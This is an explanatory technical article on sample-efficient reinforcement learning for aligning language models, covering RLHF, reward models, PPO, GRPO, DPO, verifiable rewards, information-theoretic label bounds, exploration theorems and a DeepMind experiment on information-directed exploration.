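# Sample-efficient reinforcement learning for aligning language models, and how well its results hold from lab to lab

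## What does reinforcement learning do in alignment, and what makes it efficient?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of training methods in which a system attempts a task, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Companies that build chatbots apply it late in training, when the language model already writes fluent text, to shape its behaviour, such as whether it does what the user asked or makes up facts. This is part of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Using RL this way is expensive because people, sometimes experts, have to judge answers, and the model has to write a very large number of them. Sample-efficient methods aim for the same improvement with fewer judgements or attempts.

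### From text predictor to chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, they feed a neural network a huge body of writing and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to whichever token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but nothing in the procedure favours useful or truthful continuations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant named InstructGPT. Labs have since changed many details, but the paper remains a useful example because it gives numbers for every stage.

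Supervised fine-tuning comes next. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts to predict those answers token by token, as in pre-training. A model learns to respond like an assistant from such demonstrations, but they are slow to write. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a 2026 online textbook on the subject, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

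The contractors then compared answers. Each judgement, usually a choice between two answers to the same prompt, is called a label. A label records only which answer the contractor judged better, so the chosen answer may still be wrong. Labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions. Labels are expensive too. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as a small one, and expects a buyer to throw out a good part of the early batches.

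Even a large budget cannot pay for a human verdict on every answer that a model writes during RL. Developers therefore use the labels to train a reward model, which predicts the preferences people would express. They take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

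$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. This is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred answer higher by 1, and 1.31 if the model scored it lower by 1.

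Noise in the labels is much of the reason so many are needed. When the true reward gap between two answers is 1, a single labeller picks the worse one 27% of the time. A majority vote of three labellers lowers the error to about 18% but costs three times as much. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who produced their training data 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which labellers agree with each other.

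### The RL step

In the RL stage, the language model is a policy, a rule for choosing the next token, and each complete attempt it makes at a prompt is a rollout. Training repeatedly draws a prompt, has the policy write a rollout, scores the rollout with the reward model, and adjusts the policy. InstructGPT's RL stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The whole procedure, from labels through reward model to RL, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

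The simplest rule for the adjustment is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write it for language models in two lines, for a prompt $x$ and a rollout $y$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

$$\Delta\theta \propto \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

The second line is the update. Its last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$ so that the policy $\pi_\theta$ becomes more likely to write the same rollout again. The bracket compares the rollout's score $R$ with a baseline $b$, such as the average score so far, to set the size of the step and whether it goes forwards or backwards. If all answers to an easy prompt score between 5 and 6, an update without a baseline pushes every sampled answer up, including the poor ones, and the policy improves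 only because the good ones are pushed slightly harder. With $b$ = 5.5, the update pushes the weaker answers down. The baseline doesn't change the direction of the update averaged over many rollouts, but it greatly reduces the noise, so the policy needs fewer rollouts to make the same progress.

The first line contains the KL penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before RL, and the logarithm measures how much more likely the rollout is under the current policy than under the reference model. The average of this logarithm over the policy's rollouts is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a rollout has a reward of 2.0 and is about 150 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm is about 5. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, which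 leaves a score of 1.5. Against a baseline of 1.0, the update still makes the rollout more likely, but half as strongly as without the penalty.

The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones people judged. Training pushes the policy towards answers that score well, including some that the reward model overrates. Over-optimization is training past the point where a higher measured reward still means a better answer. OpenAI added the penalty to InstructGPT to limit over-optimization, and Ahmadian and colleagues warn that a policy trained without a penalty loses coherence.

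The effect on InstructGPT's behaviour was large. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labellers preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output fell a little, and measured social bias did not improve. Ouyang and colleagues say the model mostly reflects the wishes of their labellers and of the researchers who wrote the instructions.

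### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, differs from REINFORCE in its baseline and in its reuse of rollouts. Its baseline comes from a value model, a separate network that predicts at each token how well the rollout will turn out, so that PPO can credit some tokens of an answer more than others. To reuse rollouts, PPO computes the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the rollout. It weights each update by this ratio and stops updating on a token once the ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the desired direction, say past 1.2 for a token it is making more likely. This limit, called clipping, lets developers take several steps on one batch of rollouts without ruining the policy; Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives one to four steps as common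 practice. PPO needs a good deal of tuning and can require holding four large models in memory at once (policy, reference, reward and value models). Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that language models need PPO's additions to REINFORCE, because a pre-trained policy already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. Its updates are therefore much less erratic than those of the game-playing and robot-control systems for which researchers designed PPO. In their experiments, clipping applied less than 5% of the time, and plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3 to 20 percentage points in win rate, though they tested only models of around seven billion parameters and two families of preference data.

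*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. The policy generates a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. Each rollout's advantage, which replaces $R - b$, is its reward minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into a separate term in the loss.

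Suppose that the policy makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and that a program gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, the form of reward used in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If two attempts are correct and six are wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, with the positive ones pushing the policy towards the correct rollouts and the negative ones pushing it away from the wrong ones. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a false step that precedes a right answer also becomes more likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Later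 variants of GRPO try to reduce this waste.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the RL loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the policy that maximizes reward under a KL penalty gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant for the prompt. Turn this around, and any policy implies a reward for each answer, namely $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a constant. Put that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels, since only the gap between two answers counts. What remains is a loss that needs only the preference pairs and the two models:

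$$u(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big], \qquad L = -\log \sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the implied reward without its constant, $y_w$ the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ the function that turns a reward gap into a probability. DPO trains no separate reward model and samples no rollouts during training, so it needs far less compute than PPO. Researchers disagree about whether it gives up quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. Ahmadian and colleagues found that a version of REINFORCE with several rollouts per prompt beat DPO on every dataset and model they tried.

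### Online and offline

Standard DPO is an offline method that learns from a fixed set of labels collected beforehand. An online method collects feedback on the current policy's answers as the policy learns. This difference matters because after a few thousand updates the policy may write answers unlike any in the original comparisons, and labels comparing clumsy answers give little help in ranking good ones. Lambert reports that practitioners work on the assumption that preference data should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, but adds that there is little public evidence for this.

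Using a reward model makes the distinction between online and offline RL somewhat less clear. A lab can sample fresh rollouts at every step and score them with a reward model trained only on human labels collected before the run. Ahmadian and colleagues call this online RL because the rollouts are new. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, calls it offline RLHF because the labels are old. The paper reserves "online" for an algorithm that gathers a batch of choices, updates both the reward model and the policy a little, and gathers the next batch from the updated policy. It places periodic RLHF, which collects labels in a few large rounds and retrains after each, between the two. InstructGPT was close to offline, since most of its comparisons used answers from the supervised model, though some used answers from policies already trained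 with PPO.

### Rewards without labels

For some tasks, a program can judge the model's output. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name and applied the method to mathematics problems and to instructions that software can check, such as starting every sentence with a given letter. Other typical checks run code against unit tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, notes that RLVR removes the need to train a reward model and collect preferences, although someone still has to supply problems with known answers.

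Many RLVR systems also drop the KL penalty, as the objective in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does. One plausible reason is that an exact check of a final answer stays accurate however far the policy moves from its starting point, whereas a reward model's predictions do not. However, *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes the failure of rule-based rewards to extend to complex tasks as a key limitation of RLVR. Much of alignment, such as tact, candour or good judgement about a risky request, has no correct answer to check against, so people, or models standing in for them, still have to judge the responses.

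### History

RLHF took shape in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups applied it to language models, mainly for summarizing text. InstructGPT followed in early 2022 and ChatGPT at the end of that year, making RLHF widely known and PPO the default algorithm. DPO appeared in May 2023 as a simpler alternative. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which was first used with a learned reward model. That November, *Tulu 3* named RLVR but still used PPO. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, combined GRPO with verifiable rewards. By August of that year, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* described GRPO as the algorithm used in most RLVR systems.

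### Three budgets

A claim that a method is "ten times more efficient" is incomplete without the resource it saves. That resource may be human or expert judgement, counted in labels or hours; rollouts; or compute, which includes the updates, the memory for all the models involved, and the generation of rollouts. Sample efficiency refers to labels or rollouts, and a method can use fewer of one but more of the other. The scarcest resource depends on the task, and in preference training it is often labels. In RLVR there are no labels to save, and Lambert identifies generating rollouts as the bottleneck because reasoning models may write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more per attempt.

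Many methods use less of one resource by using more of another. GRPO saves memory by doing without a value model, but it needs more rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so seven extra rollouts turned one comparison into 36. These are much less useful than 36 separate labels because they all concern the same few answers. When OpenAI shuffled them into the data as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the quirks of its training examples and predicted new choices less accurately.

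In experiments by Asghari and colleagues, where a large model stood in for the human raters, periodic RLHF got more out of a given number of labels than offline RLHF because later labels concerned better answers. The gain grew as the rounds got shorter. But after each round, the periodic version trains a new reward model and a new policy from scratch on all the data gathered so far. Over eight rounds, it trains on one round's worth of data, then two, and so on up to eight, for a total of 36, compared with eight for a single fit at the end. It therefore needs four and a half times as much training, and shorter rounds would need even more, which is why Asghari and colleagues call the approach "computationally onerous".

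Their online algorithm avoids the retraining by updating both models a little after every 64 labels, but it needs more rollouts. For each label, the policy writes sixteen answers to one prompt, two of which the rater sees, and then sixteen more that no rater sees, to a fresh prompt. The algorithm uses all 32 rollouts to update the policy, while the offline version needs only four per label. With a nine-billion-parameter model writing ordinary chat answers, the 28 extra rollouts probably cost little compared with a person's considered judgement. But if a reasoning model writes 100,000 tokens per attempt, they could easily cost more than the labels they save.

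## How few human judgements could be enough in theory?

A human judgement between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. Identifying one of a million candidate reward models takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, so no method can do it reliably with fewer than 20 judgements.

Noise raises the floor. When labellers split 73 to 27 between two answers, each choice carries about 0.84 bits, in the sense that a compressed record of many such choices would take up 0.84 bits per choice:

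$$-0.73\log_2 0.73 - 0.27\log_2 0.27 \approx 0.84$$

However, this figure measures how unpredictable the labeller is, not how much the developer learns. A developer who has no idea which answer is better starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the labeller picks the better answer 73% of the time, a label leaves 0.84 bits of that uncertainty, so the developer learns only 0.16 bits. At that rate, learning 20 bits takes at least 125 labels. Labels provide more information when the comparison is clearer. With a reward gap of 3, labellers pick the better answer 95% of the time, and each label provides 0.71 bits.

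### Bits per rollout

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) applies a similar count to rollouts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts every token of a demonstration, so a longer demonstration supplies more information. In RL, the reward supplies a roughly constant number of bits regardless of the rollout's length. For rollouts of several thousand tokens, RL therefore gets about a thousand times less information per token than supervised fine-tuning.

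If RL takes in so little information, it should need few adjustable parameters. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, or about 320,000 bits at 1 bit per rollout. The smallest possible add-on for the eight-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the full model. One bit per rollout is the most that a right-or-wrong reward can supply. A rollout supplies 0.81 bits on average if the policy solves the problem one time in four, and about 0.01 bits if it succeeds one time in a thousand.

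The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares such figures with pre-training, where it estimates that GPT-4 had room to store about 3 bits per token of text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that, by this accounting, RL should be extremely inefficient, yet its successes with language models have kept growing. A likely reason is that bits do not measure usefulness. In pre-training, a model mostly learns the vocabulary, facts and styles of an enormous range of text, whereas a reward selects among things the model can already do. InstructGPT's small RL stage, for example, contributed to a large change in behaviour.

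*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, collects other replies from researchers. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a reward confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the model more than one confirming a one-in-ten solution. The rare success provides about 20 bits and the common one 3.3, although the policy needs a million attempts on average to find the rare one. Susan Zhang observes that the number of bits is constant because there is only a single score at the end, and that scoring intermediate steps would provide more information for longer rollouts.

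### Coverage

The theoretical minimum also assumes that the labelled data include enough of the kinds of answers a better policy would give. Suppose that the current policy admits ignorance in one answer out of 1,000, and that a better policy would do so half the time. Ten thousand comparisons between pairs of the current policy's answers will contain only about 20 such admissions, and a reward model trained on them has to generalise from those few to all the others. Theorists measure this mismatch with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the policy of interest and its probability in the labelled data. Here it is at least 500. If the current policy admitted ignorance only once in a million answers, the 10,000 comparisons would probably contain no examples.

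Poor coverage may help explain the disappointing results of an early study of scaling in RLHF. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models of 9 to 200 billion parameters and mostly studied mathematics, programming and science questions. With over 200,000 prompts for RL, the reward model's scores rose throughout training, but test performance improved quickly and then almost levelled off. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF also fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the reward model, which had learned from the supervised model's answers, while the policy's answers grew less like those during training.

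Another measurement from that study fits this explanation. When the reward model picked the best of several answers from a policy, the results improved much more than when PPO trained on its scores. Picking from a fixed policy keeps the answers closer to those the reward model was trained on, though a weakness in PPO could produce the same pattern. More data did improve the reward model itself, and for a given number of training examples, new problems helped more than extra solutions to old ones. For policy training, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse, and suggests that good prompts are scarce. Both studies concern RLHF with a learned reward model, so their plateaus do not show that RL with a reliable checker would level off too.

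### What the theorems measure

Theorists ask how many labels a method needs to approach the best policy under the KL-regularized objective,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

which is the average reward minus the KL penalty. In the theorems, $r$ is the true reward behind people's choices, which the method can only estimate. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximizes $J$ and $\pi_t$ the one in use when the method asks for label $t$, the regret after $T$ labels is the total shortfall along the way:

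$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big)$$

The number of labels needed depends on how fast regret grows. In ordinary RL, without the KL penalty, the best achievable worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, average regret falls to 0.01 after 10,000 labels. If regret grows only like $\log T$, about 650 labels are enough. Offline results use a related measure, the number of labels needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

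### Optimism

One remedy for poor coverage is to steer the policy towards answers whose quality is uncertain. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) first prove that online DPO can fail without this steering. Online DPO repeatedly samples two answers from the policy, has them labelled, and refits the policy on all the labels so far. Their example has only two possible answers, and the reference model hardly ever gives the better one. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, online DPO can remain at least 1/8 short of the optimum until it has used more than $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ labels, which is about 134,000 at $\beta$ = 0.01. A few dozen direct comparisons could settle a clear difference between two answers, but the policy almost never generates the better one. The result depends heavily on a small $\beta$, though, and at $\beta$ = 0.05 it rules out success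 only for the first six labels.

Their own method, XPO, takes one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference model. It then chooses the policy that minimizes

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde{y}_i|x_i) + \sum_i L_i(\pi)$$

where $L_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ is the reference model's answer. The term with $\alpha$ is an exploration bonus. It lowers the probability of answers that the reference model wrote, which leaves more for other answers. This follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty: act as though untried options were good, and either they are, or the feedback corrects the mistake.

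Xie and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, XPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after this many labels:

$$\frac{C\,(V+R)^2\,e^{4R}\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

$R$ is the range of the rewards, and $V/\beta$ limits how far an answer's log-probability may move from its value under the reference model. The factor $\log|\Pi|$ corresponds to the information floor because it grows with the number of bits needed to single out one candidate policy. $C$, the coverability, is the coverage coefficient under the best possible choice of answers to label. In the example with two answers, labelling each equally often makes $C$ at most 2, however rarely the reference model gives the better one. XPO therefore avoids needing a number of judgements that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

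The guarantee does not give a usable number of labels for a real language model. With 16 bits for each of eight billion parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is around 100 billion. Training only the smallest LoRA add-on would still leave it in the tens of millions. The bound also grows steeply with the reward range, since going from 1 to 3 multiplies the factor $e^{4R}$ alone by about 3,000. The proof also assumes that the candidates include the optimal policy, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that every update finds the true minimum of the loss. Ordinary training cannot guarantee the last of these, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks, which is also when XPO should help most. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly fewer labels.

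### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a method can do without the bonus. After each label, the method fits the most likely reward model and moves to the policy that is optimal for that model. As in XPO, each new comparison pairs an answer from this policy with one from the reference model. The regret grows only like $\log T$. Offline, the number of labels needed grows like $1/\varepsilon$, without the pessimistic estimates that earlier methods used to guard against sparse data.

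The proof relies on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward function gives each answer between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. Any answer the optimal policy favours therefore has some probability under the reference model. The largest factor is 2.7 at $\beta$ = 1, about 22,000 at 0.1, and about 10⁴³ at 0.01. The regret bound contains the same factor, so it becomes useless at the small values of $\beta$ where Xie and colleagues show that passive exploration fails. The two results are compatible because ordinary sampling can find the optimal policy's answers when the penalty is strong, but may take far too long when it is weak.

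Under the offline bound, the number of labels that guarantees success rises steeply as $\beta$ falls. Suppose there are a million candidate reward functions, the labelled answers come from the reference model, and the aim is to come within 0.1 of the optimum with 95% confidence. The theorem then guarantees success with about 20,000 labels at $\beta$ = 1 and about 13 trillion at $\beta$ = 0.1. These are upper bounds, so a method may need far fewer labels, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

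Wu and colleagues also prove versions of both results without the Bradley-Terry assumption. These cover preferences that no reward can represent, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The theorems still require a finite list of candidates that includes the true one, and an exact calculation of the optimal policy after every label, which PPO can only approximate. The online bound also depends on the Eluder dimension, which they do not estimate for a language model. It roughly measures how often new comparisons can contradict the predictions of a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. Their simulations used six fixed answers and $\beta$ = 1, a setting that favours greedy sampling, but optimistic methods still had slightly lower regret.

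### Building a bonus that works

Even where exploration is worthwhile, the bonus can fail to encourage it. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) examine a standard formula that favours reward models under which the best policy would achieve a high value of $J$. They prove that with the usual KL penalty, training with this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. One way to see why is that adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt increases the bonus but leaves the gaps between answers unchanged. Under several other measures of distance from the reference model, the bonus draws the policy back towards answers that the reference model already favours.

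Their replacement pushes the policy more strongly towards answers that the reference model seldom writes. They prove that a wide family of formulas has this property, including any suitable function that decreases as the policy's probability of an answer rises. XPO's bonus, as implemented, belongs to this family, so their criticism of the general formula does not apply to it. However, the theorem covers only the direction of the push, not how many labels are needed. It also treats an answer as uncertain if the reference model rarely writes it. In a language model, most rare strings of tokens are rare because they are nonsense, and too large a bonus would use up labels on them.

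The measured gains on ordinary prompts were small. After three rounds of training, with a reward model in place of human labellers, Mistral models trained with Li and colleagues' three bonuses beat the starting model in 79.7% to 81.0% of comparisons, versus 78.4% for plain iterative DPO. On Llama 3, the win rates were 74.3% to 75.0% with the bonuses and 73.1% with plain DPO. XPO beat plain DPO by 1.3 points on Mistral and lost to it by 0.7 on Llama 3. The bonuses helped more on about 12,000 mathematics problems that another model had failed to solve in two attempts. Across three mathematics tests, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 57% to about 62%. This fits the theory, since exploration should matter most when good answers are rare.

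### Easy and hard problems

All these label bounds cover the worst case, and a particular set of comparisons may be much easier. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how many labels it takes to predict the preferred answer in every pair from a fixed pool. For each pair, their method keeps an interval that probably contains the true reward gap. An interval from 1 to 5 already shows which answer is better, but one from −0.2 to 0.3 doesn't, because it includes zero. Many earlier methods would label the first pair next because its interval is wider, while Zhao and Jun's method would label the second because its better answer is still unclear.

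In their theorem, the main term in the number of labels is the squared uncertainty about a pair divided by its squared reward gap, for the pair where this ratio is largest, when labels are allocated among pairs in the best possible way. They also prove a lower bound on the labels needed by any method that is reliable on all such problems. The main term is within a constant factor of this bound, about 2.8 if no reward gap exceeds 3 and about 19 if none exceeds 5. Their rule can need far fewer labels than spreading them evenly. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, spreading labels evenly takes 100/0.1², or 10,000, while a simplified version of their rule takes 100 + 1/0.1², or 200.

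The proof assumes that the reward is a fixed weighted sum of known features, but training a neural reward model usually changes the features too. It also rules out exact ties, because no number of labels could settle them. Near-ties reveal a problem with the goal itself, since the pair with a gap of 0.1 takes about half of the 200 labels even though choosing the wrong answer would lower the reward by only 0.1. Because the pool is fixed, labelling it perfectly gives no information about better answers outside it. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy trained on it. Experiments such as Google DeepMind's can test this by comparing the trained policies.

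## Does choosing which answers to compare save labels?

Active exploration means choosing which answers to have judged so that the model learns as much as possible from each judgement. In the largest reported saving, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF on 200,000. However, their algorithm also differs from offline RLHF in ways other than how it chooses answers, and all the labels came from a reward model rather than people.

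### The DeepMind experiment

The policy was a nine-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. The researchers drew 202,000 prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, mathematics, science and other topics. They set aside 1,000 for tuning the algorithms and 1,000 for the final evaluation, which left 200,000 for training. Each training prompt produced one label, and the labels arrived in batches of 64.

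They compared offline, periodic and online RLHF with a fourth algorithm, information-directed exploration. The periodic version started a new round after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. In the online version, the rater compared two randomly picked answers from the policy's sixteen answers to each prompt. Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, except that it picks the two answers whose comparison should be most informative.

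The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the policy, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a probability of preferring one to the other, and chose at random with that probability. For each evaluation prompt, the same model estimated how likely a rater was to prefer the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

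All four algorithms train the policy with a variant of REINFORCE that works on pairs of answers. If the learned reward model gives an answer a probability $p$ of beating the other one, the update for that answer has strength $p - \tfrac12$. At $p = 0.8$, that answer gets +0.3 and the other gets −0.3. This limits the effect of badly overrating an answer, since a reward gap of 3 gives a strength of 0.45 and a gap of 7 gives only 0.50. The update also includes a KL penalty, measured against a running average of the policy's own recent parameters instead of the starting model. The penalty therefore slows changes to the policy but still lets it move far from the starting model over time.

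### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online algorithms had a serious weakness. The win rate rose for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or postpone it by lowering the learning rate, but in their tests both remedies gave a worse policy than their own solution. They add a small positive number $\epsilon$, the affirmative nudge, to every update:

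$$p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

The paper does not give the value of $\epsilon$. If it were 0.05, the strengths of +0.3 and −0.3 would become +0.35 and −0.25, so the policy would learn slightly more from the better answer than from the worse one. With $\epsilon$ added, training no longer collapsed, even at the full learning rate.

Adding a constant to every update may keep the policy coherent because of how the answers are sampled, though the paper does not test this explanation. When the policy writes answers for the rater, it chooses each token from the five most probable ones. Making these answers more likely therefore tends to move probability towards the top five tokens and away from the thousands of others, most of which would be nonsense at that point in the text. If the policy instead sampled from its full distribution, the constant would only shift the baseline, and its effect would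 cancel out on average.

### Which pair to ask about

Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. To choose among them, information-directed exploration estimates where its reward model is unreliable, using an ensemble of 100 slightly different reward models. Each member adds two small networks to the main reward model. One has random weights that never change, so the members start out with different predictions. The other is trained on the labels and corrects those predictions. The members' predictions converge on kinds of answers that appear often in the labelled data, while their random differences remain on unfamiliar ones. The members all share the main model's processing of the text, so together they add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

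Every member predicts the probability that the rater will prefer one answer to the other. The algorithm sends the rater the pair for which these predictions have the largest variance, that is, the largest average squared distance from their mean. Suppose there are only three members. For one pair they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and for another 0.52, 0.5 and 0.48. Both sets average 0.5, so a rule that looked only at the average would treat the pairs as equally uncertain. The variances are very different:

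$$\frac{0.4^2+0^2+0.4^2}{3}\approx 0.107 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.02^2+0^2+0.02^2}{3}\approx 0.0003$$

Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 cannot both be right, and a label helps show which is wrong. With predictions of 0.52, 0.5 and 0.48, all the members predict that raters would split almost evenly, so a label would be nearly random. If each member is equally likely to be right, a label on the pair with widely spread predictions provides 0.35 bits of information about which member is right, compared with less than 0.001 bits for a label on the other pair.

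This separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more labels. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from disagreement or randomness in the judgements themselves, and more labels do not remove it. Zhao and Jun's rule, which is designed to settle even near-ties, would keep selecting the pair with predictions from 0.48 to 0.52, whereas DeepMind's rule would skip it.

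In one of the DeepMind examples, the task is to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so having a rater compare them would be of little use. A comparison of the highest-variance pair, "positive" and "Neutral.", would be more informative. However, the researchers produced these examples before training the ensemble on any labels, when the differences between its members were still random. The rule was therefore probably just finding answers that the language model represents very differently. It can start to identify gaps in the reward model's knowledge only after training on labels has made the members agree about familiar kinds of answers.

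### Ten times measured, a thousand times projected

On the evaluation prompts, offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 labels to match what information-directed exploration achieved with 20,000. This gain of a little over tenfold reflects every difference between the two algorithms, including information-directed exploration's fresh answers throughout training, its nudge and its use of eight times as many rollouts per label. Online RLHF has all of those features but gives the rater random pairs, so comparing it with information-directed exploration reveals the effect of choosing pairs. Information-directed exploration also did better than online RLHF, but Asghari and colleagues didn't quantify that advantage.

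Even the measured ratio is less precise than it seems, because it compares how many labels two methods need to reach the same win rate, and the offline method's win rate rises slowly as labels are added. Suppose that a tenfold increase in offline labels raises the win rate from 65% to 70%. Near the top of that range, a one-point error in the win rate would change the estimated label count by a factor of about 1.7. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the standard error of a 70% win rate can be as large as 1.4 points, although grading both policies on the same prompts should cancel some of the error.

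The projected gain is much larger. The researchers fitted the same type of curve to each algorithm's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and $b$ determines how fast the remaining losses shrink. By extending the curves, they project that their algorithm would do as well with a million labels as offline RLHF would with a billion.

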